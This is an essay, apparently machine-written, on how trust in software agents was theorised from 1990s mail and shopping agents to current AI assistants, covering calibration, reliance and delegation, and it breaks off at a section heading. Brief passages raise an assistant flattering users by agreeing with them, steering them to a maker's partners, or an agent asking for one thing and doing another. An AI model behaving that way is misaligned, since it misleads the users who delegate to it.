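# Developing and Calibrating Trust in Software Agents: The Early Work and What It Says About Current Assistants

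## What software agents were, and why trusting them was a problem

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person without step-by-step direction. In the 1990s, university and company laboratories built agents that sorted mail, scheduled meetings, recommended films and haggled over second-hand CDs. Many were interface agents, which work beside a user inside an application such as a mail reader or a calendar. Their builders soon faced the question of when a person should let such a program act for them, which programming alone could not settle. The question has returned with assistants that run on large language models, which are far more capable and handle a much wider range of tasks.

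Agents became a buzzword around 1994. Nwana and Ndumu, in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, a sceptical review from British Telecom's laboratories, thought this was connected to the World Wide Web taking off in the same years. Researchers never quite agreed on what the word meant. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, collected the qualities that various researchers wanted in an agent, including taking initiative, running continuously, adapting to its user and having a believable personality, and conceded that no existing agent had them all. Thomas Erickson, a designer at Apple, thought people were confusing what a program does (noticing events, interpreting them and acting on its own) with how it looks on the screen. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, he separated the two. A meeting scheduler could follow the same rules whether it appeared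 as an electronic secretary with a face or as a plain calendar that offers some slots and withholds others. The problem of trusting an agent starts with what the program does, whatever it looks like.

### From direct manipulation to delegation

Most software of the period instead used what Ben Shneiderman, who ran the human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, had named "direct manipulation" in 1982. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the printed record of the two researchers' public debates, gives his criteria: the user selects things by pointing, every action is quick, small and reversible, and the display responds within 100 milliseconds. Dragging a mail message into a folder is a typical case. Nothing moves unless the user moves it, and if the message lands in the wrong folder, the user sees this at once and drags it back.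 The user still has to trust that the message will be there tomorrow, but rarely has to accept a judgement that the program made.

Alan Kay, one of the inventors of the graphical interface, doubted that this would work for large networks. In a passage that Etzioni and Weld quote, he argued that nobody wants to spend hours searching hundreds of networks by hand, and that background processes should pursue the user's goals instead. People would then manage agents rather than objects. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Laboratory, made the same case by comparing such work to making a bed. He knew how to do it properly but was glad to have somebody else do it, and he felt no more attachment to filing documents or filtering mail. He wrote that he would hand these jobs to "agents I trust", mentioning trust only in passing, though it was the main difficulty. His favourite comparison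 was with a butler. In an extract from *Being Digital* (1995) that Elon University reproduces, the agent answers the phone, decides when to disturb its owner and may even tell a white lie on the owner's behalf.

Pattie Maes, also at the Media Laboratory, turned the idea into working programs. In her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, quoted in Brandeis University's *Agents* lecture notes, she objected that direct manipulation makes the user start every task and monitor every event. She proposed "indirect management", in which both the person and the program can start tasks.

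Maxims, a mail agent built by her group, illustrates the difference. According to MIT News, it ranked messages by sender and worked out which to archive, forward or delete. It learned by watching how its user handled mail, an approach that fits the gradual handover of work. Once it had enough training, it displayed a recommended action in an extra column beside each message. The user has to look at a recommendation, and can catch a mistake then. If the agent goes on to delete the message itself, the user no longer has to look, but loses that chance to catch a mistake.

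Users of the Internet Softbot, which Etzioni and Weld's group was building at the University of Washington, were further removed from the work. They said what they wanted, and the program worked out how and where to get it. If asked to print a file quickly, the Softbot checked the queues and the condition of nearby printers. If asked for every report by a certain researcher that was not already on the local disk, it found his machine, listed his reports, compared them with the local files and fetched the missing ones. Such a program is appealing because the user doesn't have to follow these steps, but this also makes it hard to know whether the program took the right ones.

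### What delegation costs

In *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis doubted that people would delegate gladly once the programs were good enough, as enthusiasts tended to assume. Their reason was that people often avoid delegating even to other people. Delegating means handing over a task while remaining accountable for the result, and Milewski and Lewis identified four burdens this creates. The person has to judge whether the delegate is competent, monitor what it does, communicate the goal, and live with some anxiety over lost control.

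A user of Maxims would face all four. Before letting it delete anything, she has to find out whether it can tell a newsletter from an invoice. Once it starts deleting, she has to check the deleted messages now and then, which uses up some of the time she saved. She has to find a way to tell it that mail from one client matters this month but won't next month. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, she may be uneasy about what she isn't seeing. She would face almost none of this if she sorted messages into folders herself.

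Builders also worried about how users would tell an agent their goals. Etzioni and Weld accepted that an agent like theirs is useful only if stating a request is easier than doing the job. They gave the Softbot a goal language based on formal logic to express complicated requests, and let users fill in on-screen forms because few people want to type logic. They also wanted the program to ask questions, as a human assistant might ask whether a parcel has to arrive by eight when nine would be much cheaper. When they wrote, the Softbot could do very little of that.

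Judging a program's competence is hard because people judge from the first thing they see. Erickson watched this happen with DowQuest, a commercial news database that accepted questions in ordinary English. It threw out the common words and ran a statistical search on the rest, without interpreting the question. New users assumed that it understood them, and when the first list of articles contained obvious misfits, some decided that it was no good and never came back. They missed its best feature, a second step in which the user marks good articles and the system looks for similar ones. Other users reached that step but misread the result. The article they had marked came back at the top of the new list because it was the closest match to itself, and they concluded that the database had nothing else to offer. These users first overestimated the program and then underestimated it.

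Nwana and Ndumu pointed out that an agent that has to build a model of its user may not be worth having for a mundane task, and may be unable to help with a complicated one unless it deeply understands both the user and the task, which no program then did. They quoted the builders of CAP, a calendar agent from Carnegie Mellon University that helped its user schedule meetings. In 1994 those builders had written that nobody had yet shown that what such systems learn could significantly reduce a user's workload. Nwana and Ndumu considered the question still open in 1999. Trust affects how much work an agent saves, since a user who can safely stop checking it is spared the effort of monitoring, but she must first put effort into judging its competence.

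### Control, safety and privacy

The fourth drawback, anxiety over lost control, was the main concern of Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist and a leading writer on design. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1997) predicted that the chief difficulties would be social, not technical. He argued that people need to feel in control of their lives, and that an agent that ranks their mail, answers it and books their appointments threatens that feeling. Drivers, he noted, took decades to accept the automatic choke and the automatic transmission, and most passengers, himself included, would refuse to board an aircraft without pilots. He thought such reluctance had some basis, because large computer systems did go out of control, and agents built separately by different makers were bound to interfere with one another.

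Norman therefore asked engineers to make sure that agents really were under control, and designers to give users a picture of what the agents were doing that was accurate enough to reassure them. With that picture, a user could trace what an agent had done, undo any steps she objected to, and rely on it to ask before doing anything expensive. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

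Undoing an action is harder when an agent took it. In an ordinary program, an "undo" command is enough because the user knows what she just did. Erickson pointed out that when a program acts on its own initiative, the user may not notice until much later, may notice only a side effect, and may not know what to reverse. In one of Apple's buildings, an energy management system switched off the lights in offices it registered as empty. If such a system logs its action as shutting down a power subsystem, someone searching the log for the fourth-floor lights will have trouble finding the right entry.

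Norman expected that people would at first want to know about every action an agent took for them. Once they had come to trust it, full reports would annoy them, so they should be able to turn the reporting down. He thought the full record should still be available, and compared it to a bank statement, which many people like to review each month although they seldom find an error. Norman presented all of this as conjecture, using phrases such as "I imagine" and "I suspect". He did not pursue the risk that a user who turns the reports down because the agent has behaved well will have less chance of noticing if it starts to behave badly.

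Norman took safety to mean that an agent must not harm its owner's body, mind or finances. He asked how anyone could guarantee this when agents might arrive from outside, in the mail or as part of new software, without the owner's knowledge. He treated privacy as a form of control with added legal and cultural complications. He had seen a demonstration in which an agent arrived inside a mail message, asked permission to search the recipient's address book and sent what it found back to the sender. The demonstration was benign, but the agent could as easily have asked for one thing and done another, and the recipient couldn't have told the difference.

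### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

Shneiderman and Maes debated these issues publicly twice in 1997, at a January conference on intelligent interfaces and in March at CHI 97, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He said people will take responsibility for what they do with a computer if they understand the display, can predict what the system will do and feel in control of it. He also made the psychological argument that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, according to an announcement from CHI 97.

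He also argued that a good display lets people find things that no programmer would have told an agent to look for. His laboratory had plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The limit was 25 days, and a great many cases exceeded it. The plot also showed some odd lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found cases from one county on one day, all for narcotics possession, which turned out to be the result of drug raids. An agent told only to report late decisions would not have pointed out the raids.

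Maes answered that such displays suit well-organised data and professional users. The web was neither organised nor stable, and the new computer users could not program their video recorders. She argued that people have to delegate when they have more work than they can attend to. Her best example was her car, which she wouldn't repair herself even if the engine had a perfect interface for repairs, because she didn't want to spend her time that way. She would give up control over the details so long as the mechanic did a more or less satisfactory job. She did not want agents to replace direct manipulation, and said that users must always be able to bypass the agent and do the work themselves.

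In his reply, Shneiderman praised Firefly, the entertainment recommender that had grown out of Maes's work, and observed that its website never used the word "agent" and that people operated it by clicking on things. He welcomed adaptation if it stayed "below the table", as when a computer rearranges files on a disk without changing what the user sees. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible, but insisted that they were still agents, since Firefly tracked people's tastes and made suggestions they hadn't requested. Her argument seems stronger. A computer has rearranged a disk correctly if the user can still get the files back, but there is no single correct choice of which messages to delete, and users see the effects of mistakes.

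Maes's position on mistakes was weaker. When an audience member asked about cockpits and hospitals, she said that she worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. But Maxims could delete mail, and Kasbah, another of her laboratory's projects, bought and sold goods. A Kasbah user might tell an agent to sell a CD for $12, to go no lower than $9 and to finish within two months. The minimum price limits the damage, but agents don't come with such limits, so somebody has to design them for each task. Shneiderman told the questioner that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them.

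Shneiderman and Maes never fully agreed about responsibility. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer when the cause is a programmer or an operator. Maes replied that people should answer for their agents, and that she did not see why agents raised this problem more than other software did. Shneiderman also urged agent researchers to test their systems on real users doing real tasks. That was fair, but neither speaker reported a study comparing an agent with direct manipulation on the same task, so both were only asserting what most people want. By the end they agreed more. Maes said that users must be able to understand an agent and take control for it to succeed, and Shneiderman said he could have written her slide. Two years later, Horvitz (1999) set out principles for combining the two approaches.

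### Two steps from the transaction

*Building Trustworthy Software Agents* (Patrick, 2002) describes a problem that Maes's reply on responsibility leaves out. Someone who shops or books travel through a computer is already one step away from the transaction, because they can't see a clerk or counter. If an agent does the shopping, the user is two steps away. She no longer sees the screens where a wrong date or an extra charge would appear, so she may not notice an error until it affects her, or may never notice it.

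The Softbot illustrates the problem, although Etzioni and Weld treated it as one of reasoning, not trust. To find the cheapest direct flight, a program must conclude that it has seen every relevant flight. Etzioni and Weld called this step both essential and dangerous. The Softbot would draw this conclusion after consulting SABRE, an airline reservation system, and withdraw it if it was told of a new flight or a fare increase. If the conclusion is wrong, the user still gets a valid ticket at a plausible price, with no sign that a cheaper flight exists elsewhere. A person searching by hand might miss that flight too, but she would know which sources she had checked.

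Shneiderman gave an everyday example of the problem. During the CHI debate, Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent, while a colleague was using it to photograph the event. The camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame. The colleague didn't know this and pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman didn't find out until he went through the slides, almost all of which were useless. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, but also the colleague who used it and the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

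### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Both debaters wanted users to trust their software, but Shneiderman expected trust to come from predictability and Maes from understanding. In the discussion of the period, "trust" could mean what a person feels about an agent, what the person lets it do, or whether it deserves either. The later research is much easier to follow if these have separate names. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an agent's output or letting it act, whatever the attitude behind it. Trustworthiness is how far the agent does what the person trusts it to do.

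An office worker's mail agent can delete junk automatically if she turns that function on. If the agent is poor and would throw away invoices, she may still think highly of it but leave deletion off because her employer forbids it. In that case she trusts an untrustworthy agent but doesn't rely on it. Or she may doubt the agent but turn deletion on because she has come back from leave to 3,000 unread messages and has no time to sort them herself. She then relies on an untrustworthy agent that she doesn't trust. If the agent is excellent, she may still refuse to let it handle her mail because an older filter once lost her a contract. The agent is then trustworthy, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it.

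Researchers would therefore learn little about people's opinions of the agent by counting how many switch the function on, and they would need more than a questionnaire about those opinions to find out whether it loses invoices. The distinction also changes what a designer should aim for. Persuading this woman to trust the excellent agent would save her time, but persuading her to trust the poor one would lead to lost invoices as soon as her employer lifted the ban. Several researchers concluded that designers should aim for calibrated trust, meaning a level of trust that matches what the agent can do.

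## What trust in an agent consists of

A user who lets Maxims, the MIT mail agent, delete her messages expects it to be able to tell junk from an invoice and to keep handling her mail as she would want once she stops checking. The researchers who analyzed trust in the 1980s and 1990s drew mostly on studies of how people trust one another, and nearly all of them kept some version of the distinction between these two expectations. They disagreed over how the two combine and whether the second makes sense when applied to a program.

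### Competence and responsibility

In *Trust Between Humans and Machines, and the Design of Decision Aids* (1987), Bonnie Muir, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, set out one of the earliest detailed theories of trust in machines. She combined two existing accounts of trust between people and applied them to programs that advise people on decisions.

The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983) that the word "trust" covers several expectations. The broadest is that the natural and moral order will persist, so that floors hold and most people behave decently. People also expect technical competence from anyone in a particular role, and from some they expect fiduciary responsibility, meaning that they will put someone else's interests ahead of their own. A patient expects a surgeon to operate well and not to recommend an operation for the sake of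 the fee. Barber distinguished competence from responsibility because results usually show how competent a surgeon is, but the patient knows too little about surgery to tell whether the surgeon is taking advantage of her. He added that someone who does well in one role will not necessarily earn trust in another.

Muir's other source was *Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), in which the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust grows within couples. At first it rests on predictability, which comes from the partner's consistent behavior. After the partner has had chances to let them down and hasn't, people start to see the partner as a dependable person. Eventually they may have faith that the partner will care for them in situations that have never come up.

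Muir combined the two accounts, so that a person can hold each of Barber's expectations at each stage. The Maxims user's expectation of competence might begin at the level of predictability, when she notices that newsletters have gone to the right folder every day for two weeks. After seeing the agent sort some awkward messages correctly, she may conclude that it is a good sorter, and later she may expect it to manage kinds of mail it hasn't handled before. Her expectation of responsibility can develop in the same way. At first she may know only that she has never caught it deleting anything she wanted, and later she may assume that it would hold back in a case that neither she nor its builders foresaw.

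The scheme is useful because two people who give an agent the same score on a questionnaire may mean different things by it, for example if one has seen the agent sort 500 messages correctly and the other has only read the brochure. The order of the stages is less convincing for software, because new users of DowQuest, the news database that Erickson studied, started with something like faith and lost it when they saw the first page of results.

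Muir and Neville Moray later tested the theory on people supervising a simulated industrial process. They reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that ratings of trust rested mainly on how competent the automation seemed. No one stood to gain at the operator's expense in the simulation, so responsibility may matter more for a shopping agent whose maker earns a commission.

### Trust as a number

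In his 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, Stephen Marsh defined trust in a form that a program could calculate, so that software agents could use it to decide whether to cooperate with one another. Like the sociologist Diego Gambetta, he treated trust as a kind of probability, though his scale runs from −1, complete distrust, to just below +1. He left out +1 because it would mean blind trust, and he believed that trusting somebody involves thinking about them, which a person who trusts blindly no longer does. A value of zero can mean that two agents have only just met, or that good and bad experiences have cancelled out.

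Marsh separated basic trust, which is a general readiness to trust anyone, from general trust in a particular party and from situational trust in that party for a particular task. He trusted his brother, and would let him drive to the airport, but would not let him fly the plane. To decide whether to cooperate, an agent compares the trust it has with the trust it needs:

*situational trust = utility × importance × general trust*

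*cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance*

The agent cooperates if situational trust is above the threshold. Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much the matter means to it at the time. In *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of a later textbook, Marsh explains the difference with a prize of $10,000. The prize has the same monetary utility for everyone, but winning it matters far more to someone with an empty bank account than to a billionaire.

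Marsh had software in mind, but the truster can also be a person. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to let an agent book her a hotel. She puts the utility at 0.6, the importance at 0.8 and her general trust in the agent at 0.5, so her situational trust is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. She puts the risk at 0.4 and the agent's competence at 0.7. The threshold is then 0.4 ÷ 1.2 × 0.8, or about 0.27, which is above her situational trust, so she books the hotel herself. Now suppose some good experiences raise her general trust to 0.6. Because general trust enters both calculations, her situational trust rises to 0.29 and the threshold falls to 0.25, so she lets the agent book the hotel.

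Importance, by contrast, doesn't affect the outcome unless it is zero, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the other numbers stayed the same, she would make the same decision about her honeymoon as about a night near the airport. Marsh offered another threshold for urgent jobs, which divides by importance instead of multiplying by it, so that more urgent jobs need less trust. But importance never exceeds 1, and dividing by a fraction gives a larger result than multiplying by it, so the threshold in the example would rise from 0.27 to 0.42. Marsh called this paradoxical.

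The formulas give worse results when the woman distrusts the agent. If the agent's competence is 0.4, her general trust in it is −0.9 and the task's risk is 0.5, competence and trust add up to −0.5, which makes the threshold −0.8. Her situational trust is −0.43, which is higher, so by the formulas she should hand the task to an agent that she thinks is poor and deeply distrusts. Marsh listed cases like this in the thesis, described them as nonsensical and suggested taking general trust out of the threshold again. The version in *And so, to Calculations* leaves it out and treats any threshold below zero as zero. In that version the threshold for the hotel is 0.46 whatever her general trust, and she would keep the task in both cases. She would hand it over only if her general trust exceeded 0.95. The two versions therefore give opposite results for the same person, agent and task.

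A bigger weakness is that the trust values depend on temperament, so the same history can lead someone either to delegate a task or to keep it. Marsh calculated general trust from remembered dealings with the same party. A realist takes the average of past values, an optimist the highest and a pessimist the lowest. If the woman's past values were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, she would keep the task as a realist, with a figure of 0.5, but delegate it comfortably as an optimist, with 0.7.

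When a user has no history with an agent, Marsh sets general trust equal to basic trust and estimates competence by multiplying basic trust by the importance of the task. Both figures are based on the user's own disposition to trust and contain no information about the agent, even though she needs such information most when the agent is new. Marsh conceded that he had few concrete answers about risk. The result is also very sensitive to small errors. In the 1994 version of the hotel example, the decision changes when general trust reaches about 0.54, and no user could tell whether her trust in a program is 0.50 or 0.54.

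The numbers are easier to defend in Marsh's own setting, where a program can keep its own records and apply the same rule to them each time. He has described himself as a functionalist who cares less about whether a system really trusts than about whether it behaves as if it did. For human users, the useful part is the comparison between how much trust a person has in an agent and how much a given task requires. Someone can be right to let an agent file her newsletters but not delete her invoices, even if her opinion of it hasn't changed.

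### The beliefs behind a decision to delegate

If the woman refuses, Marsh's formulas can show that her trust fell short of the threshold, but little about what she doubts. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who worked on cognitive models in Rome, tried to list the beliefs that trust involves. *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi, 1999) summarised Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory after a 1998 workshop in Minneapolis on deception, fraud and trust among agents.

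In this theory, trust starts with a goal, because someone who wants nothing from an agent has no reason to trust it. The person must then believe that the agent is able to achieve the goal and that it actually will. Castelfranchi and Falcone called the second of these the disposition belief. She must also believe that she needs the agent, or at least that she is better off relying on it than not. For a printer, the disposition belief is little more than expecting it to be switched on and working. For an agent with intentions of its own, it includes believing that the agent intends to do the task, will stick to that intention and is confident of its own ability.

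For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust requires a decision as well as these beliefs. The person must decide to delegate the task, which means keeping the goal, not doing the job herself and not looking for somebody else to do it. Trust is thus the state of mind of a person who delegates a task, and its strength depends on how certain she is of each belief. This definition is narrower than one that treats trust purely as an attitude. The office worker whose employer forbids her to use a mail agent may hold most of the beliefs, but Castelfranchi and Falcone would not say that she trusts it with her mail.

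I think their list is more useful to a designer than Marsh's formulas.

The list separates reasons for refusing to delegate that call for different remedies. Better search results may win over a user who doubts that the agent can find good hotels. But Shneiderman thought many people enjoy doing things for themselves. If a user refuses because she enjoys choosing hotels, greater accuracy won't convince her that she is better off delegating.

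Another speaker at the workshop, Robert Demolombe, distinguished four properties that a user might trust an information-supplying agent to have. An agent is sincere if it believes what it tells the user, and credible if what it believes is true. It is co-operative if it tells her what it believes, and vigilant about a claim if it believes that claim whenever the claim is true. He defined these properties in modal logic, a formal language for reasoning about things like belief, and the definitions show what the user can conclude from each kind of trust.

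Suppose the agent tells a user that a flight costs £200. If she trusts it to be sincere, she can infer that it believes this, and if she also trusts it to be credible, she can infer that the price is right. If a cheaper flight existed, a vigilant agent would believe that it did, and a co-operative agent would then tell her, so if she trusts the agent to be both, she can infer from its silence that there is no cheaper flight. The Internet Softbot's users depended on this inference when it offered them the lowest fare, because sincerity and credibility alone would not have protected them from missing a cheaper one.

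### Contracts and controls

Some people at the workshop objected that, in business, people do not trust the agents to which they delegate and want a contract to protect them. Castelfranchi and Falcone answered that a customer with a contract still needs trust, but the contract changes whom she trusts and for what. In their view, she now trusts a third party, an authority, to watch the agent and punish it if it breaks its word. She also trusts the agent to keep its promise, whether out of honesty or because it respects or fears the authority.

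The reply works for contracts between people, but it is harder to apply to programs, because the threat of punishment can't deter a mail agent. The threat can influence only the company that makes or runs the agent, which may then test the agent more carefully or limit what it can do.

In *Trust and Control* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone argued that control can either replace trust or add to it. If a mail program doesn't let the agent delete anything, the user doesn't need to trust the agent's judgement about deletion. If the program instead moves deleted messages to a folder for 30 days, she still relies on that judgement, but a mistake does less harm. She may then be willing to delegate more, and she can learn how good the agent is by looking through the folder. In both cases she has to trust the control, and the folder offers little protection if nobody checks it.

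People easily confuse security, which is a control, with trustworthiness. Encryption can assure a buyer that a message came from a certain trader's agent and that nobody altered it on the way. But as Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi pointed out, encryption has very little to do with whether the buyer has reliable information about the trader's finances.

### Perceived risk and acceptance

Marsh made risk part of the threshold that trust must exceed. Patrick's 2002 article described shoppers who use agents as two steps away from the transaction. His model, adapted from research on why customers return to online shops, gives risk a more independent role. Feelings of trust make a person more likely to accept an agent, while perceived risk makes her less likely to. Trust grows when the agent performs predictably, gives her full information about what it is doing and seems to share her values. Perceived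 risk grows when the agent needs personal details, when it acts with more autonomy and when she is uncertain about what will happen.

Separating trust from risk explains behaviour that a single scale of trust would not. A woman may accept a film recommender she hardly trusts, because a bad film wastes an evening at most, yet turn down a banking agent she trusts much more. Designers can also lower the risk as well as try to raise trust. For example, a £50 spending limit makes a shopping agent less risky to try, even if her opinion of it stays the same.

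But the outcome in Patrick's model is acceptance, not calibrated trust. The model includes an agent's actual performance only through what users perceive, so users can accept an agent that doesn't deserve it. For example, a company could hide the agent's requests for personal data in a long form, and users would perceive less risk and accept the agent more readily, though it would be no safer. A plain warning about errors might lower acceptance but improve calibration. A designer who uses the model to raise acceptance therefore needs separate evidence that the agent merits it. The spending limit justifies greater acceptance because it reduces the actual risk as well as the perceived risk.

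### Whether a program can have motives to trust

Each of these accounts includes something beyond competence. Barber and Muir called it responsibility, Castelfranchi and Falcone called it willingness, and Patrick wrote of shared values. All of these concern motives when applied to people. Many philosophers think this part of trust cannot apply to a program.

The objection to trusting machines usually starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separates trusting someone from merely counting on them. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours were said to set their clocks by it. If he had slept in one day, they would have been annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. Baier argued that when people trust someone, they depend on that person's good will and can feel betrayed if it fails. According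 to the objection, only something that can bear good or ill will towards a person can betray her, and a program bears neither, so it can disappoint her but cannot betray her trust. Philosophers call the attitude she can still have towards the program "reliance", by which they mean a kind of expectation and not the act of using it.

People talk as if they trusted machines. The philosophical paper *Trust* counts automatic pilots and other smart machines among the things people trust, along with friends, officials and institutions, though not all in the same way. Marsh, in *The Elephant in the Room*, argues that a trusted party need not even know that the person trusting it exists, as when someone trusts a government. This weakens any version of the objection that requires the trusted party to respond to the person who trusts it. It doesn't answer Baier, since a government consists of people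 who can have good or bad intentions towards citizens they have never met.

A better reply is that trusting an agent includes trusting the people who made it. If a mail agent starts moving advertisers' messages to the top of the inbox, its user can reasonably feel betrayed by the company that decided to sell those places. Lee and See later used a similar idea in their framework for trust in automation, which includes the designer's purpose among the bases of trust. Barber's responsibility can then be applied to software as the expectation that the maker built and runs the agent in the user's interest.

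It works best when the maker decided what the program would do. It fits Maxims slightly less well, because the agent learned its habits from its user. It fits current assistants much less well, because their makers train them on vast amounts of text and then adjust their behaviour, without writing out how they should respond to each request. If a company deliberately makes an assistant favour its partners' hotels, the user's complaint is about the company's motives. If the assistant has picked up an unintended tendency to agree with whatever she says, the company may be guilty only of poor testing, but she would still need to know about the tendency before asking the assistant to check her business plan.

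Both positions have recent defenders. In *AI and Trust* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that people will mistake AI systems for friends when they are services, and that the companies behind them will be able to exploit the confusion. He wants governments to make those companies trustworthy by law. On this view, a user who wonders whether her assistant means well should ask about the company that runs it.

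Anthropic, which makes Claude, comes closer to treating the assistant itself as something to trust. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company describes the values and character it hopes Claude has, and says that people should be able to rightly trust Claude given the evidence they have. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in using such language. But it also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, because training is imperfect and may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing. That admission is a reason not to rely on the maker's intentions alone, since a well-meaning company can still produce an assistant that behaves badly.

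Schneier seems right that betrayal and blame belong with people and companies. But a user can decide whether to delegate to an assistant without settling whether it has a will. She does need to believe that it will do what it is able to do for her, a belief Castelfranchi and Falcone called disposition. This adds little to a belief in competence when the agent is a printer, but it is a separate belief when an assistant could find the cheapest hotel and might recommend another one. The belief can then be false because of a commission or an accident of training.

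It is also harder to check, for the reason Barber gave about surgeons. The woman can test the assistant's competence on cities she knows well, but she can't conclude from this that it will serve her equally well in a city where she wouldn't recognise a bad recommendation.

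## What makes trust calibrated, and how to measure it

A woman may be right to believe that her assistant can find good hotels and will recommend them, but still hold that belief too strongly. Automation researchers agreed early that trust should be calibrated, but measuring calibration has proved harder. A person's trust can be right on average without helping her judge a particular answer.

### From decision aids to agents

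According to *The More You Know* (2019), a study of automated driving, Muir held in her 1987 article on decision aids that a person's trust should exactly match what a system can do and how it actually performs. On this view, a design that lowers people's trust in a poor decision aid is an improvement.

Milewski and Lewis applied the idea to software agents in 1997, writing that too little trust and too much are equally dangerous. The drawbacks of delegation they identified help explain why they worried about both. Someone who trusts a mail agent too much stops monitoring it before she knows what it does with invoices. Someone who trusts it too little repeats its work by rereading every message it has sorted.

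In the same year Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it when it isn't up to the job, from disuse, which is rejecting it when it would have helped. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

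Lee and See connected these behaviours to trust, the attitude behind them. They drew a graph with the automation's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it and may lead to misuse, while what they called distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse. "Undertrust" is a clearer word than "distrust", because a person can trust an agent a good deal but still less than its capability warrants.

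According to *The More You Know*, the absence of both misuse and disuse reflects calibrated trust. But an office worker may overtrust a poor mail agent and never misuse it because her employer forbids her to use it, so a researcher can't safely infer calibrated trust from that absence alone.

A person's trust can also be at the right level by accident. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from research on automation, that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a man trusts an agent to be right about 80% of the time because he likes its tone, and that figure happens to be correct. His trust wouldn't fall if the agent got worse. Researchers therefore usually vary how good the agent is and check whether people rely on it more or less as a result.

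### Resolution and specificity

One of Lee and See's terms for this kind of responsiveness is resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose one agent is right 60% of the time and another 95%. A user who expects 75% from the first and 80% from the second overtrusts the first and undertrusts the second. Her trust has poor resolution because a large difference in ability has produced only a small difference in trust.

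Resolution can disappear altogether. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked repeatedly with AI advisors of different quality. Unless the researchers told them the correct answers afterwards, an advisor that had been wrong on every earlier trial persuaded them as much as one that had always been right.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the agent or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a user might trust a mail agent to file newsletters but not to recognise invoices, because it does the first well and the second badly. If functional specificity is low, she has one opinion of the whole agent. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows short-term changes in how well the agent works. She might trust it less in the week when a new client starts sending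 invoices in an unfamiliar format, and more once it has learned to recognise them. If temporal specificity is low, her trust reflects only long-term changes.

People find functional specificity difficult even when they have the information they need. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants supervised four drones, each with an automated agent that identified targets in images. Participants could look at an image before deciding whether the agent was right. For some participants all four agents were always right, while for others one of the four was right only 70% of the time.

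Participants who were told how the agents performed trusted the faulty one least, so they distinguished between the agents to some extent. But its faults also made them trust the three perfect agents less, and check those agents more often, than informed participants with four perfect agents did. Participants who received no performance information showed no significant differences in trust.

This problem is more serious for current assistants than it was for a program that only sorted mail. The same assistant may draft a letter, add up expenses and summarise a contract, and a user with a single opinion of it will apply that opinion to all three.

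### Two users who accept 80 answers

A numerical example shows the difference between calibration and resolution. Suppose an agent gives the right answer on 80 of 100 tasks, and two users, Ana and Ben, each accept 80 of its answers. Ben can usually tell right answers from wrong ones, but Ana can't, so she accepts 80% of each. A user handles a task correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

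| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 18 |
| Tasks handled correctly | 68 | 96 |

Both users' trust in the agent averages 80%, which is exactly how often it is right. A researcher who looked only at averages would call both users perfectly calibrated. But they differ in resolution, which here means how well their trust distinguishes the agent's right answers from its wrong ones, and this makes a difference of 28 tasks in every hundred.

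If Ana had accepted every answer, she would have handled 80 tasks correctly instead of 68. Matching her acceptance rate to the agent's accuracy hurt her because she had no way to tell which 20 answers to reject. Ben must have had some clue, such as his own knowledge of the subject or signs of doubt in the agent's answers. Even a careful person can't do what Ben did if right and wrong answers look the same.

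Telling people how accurate an agent is on average may not help them much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its predictions. If the AI was as accurate during the experiment as it had been before, they would have done better by accepting all its predictions.

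### What questionnaires and acceptance rates miss

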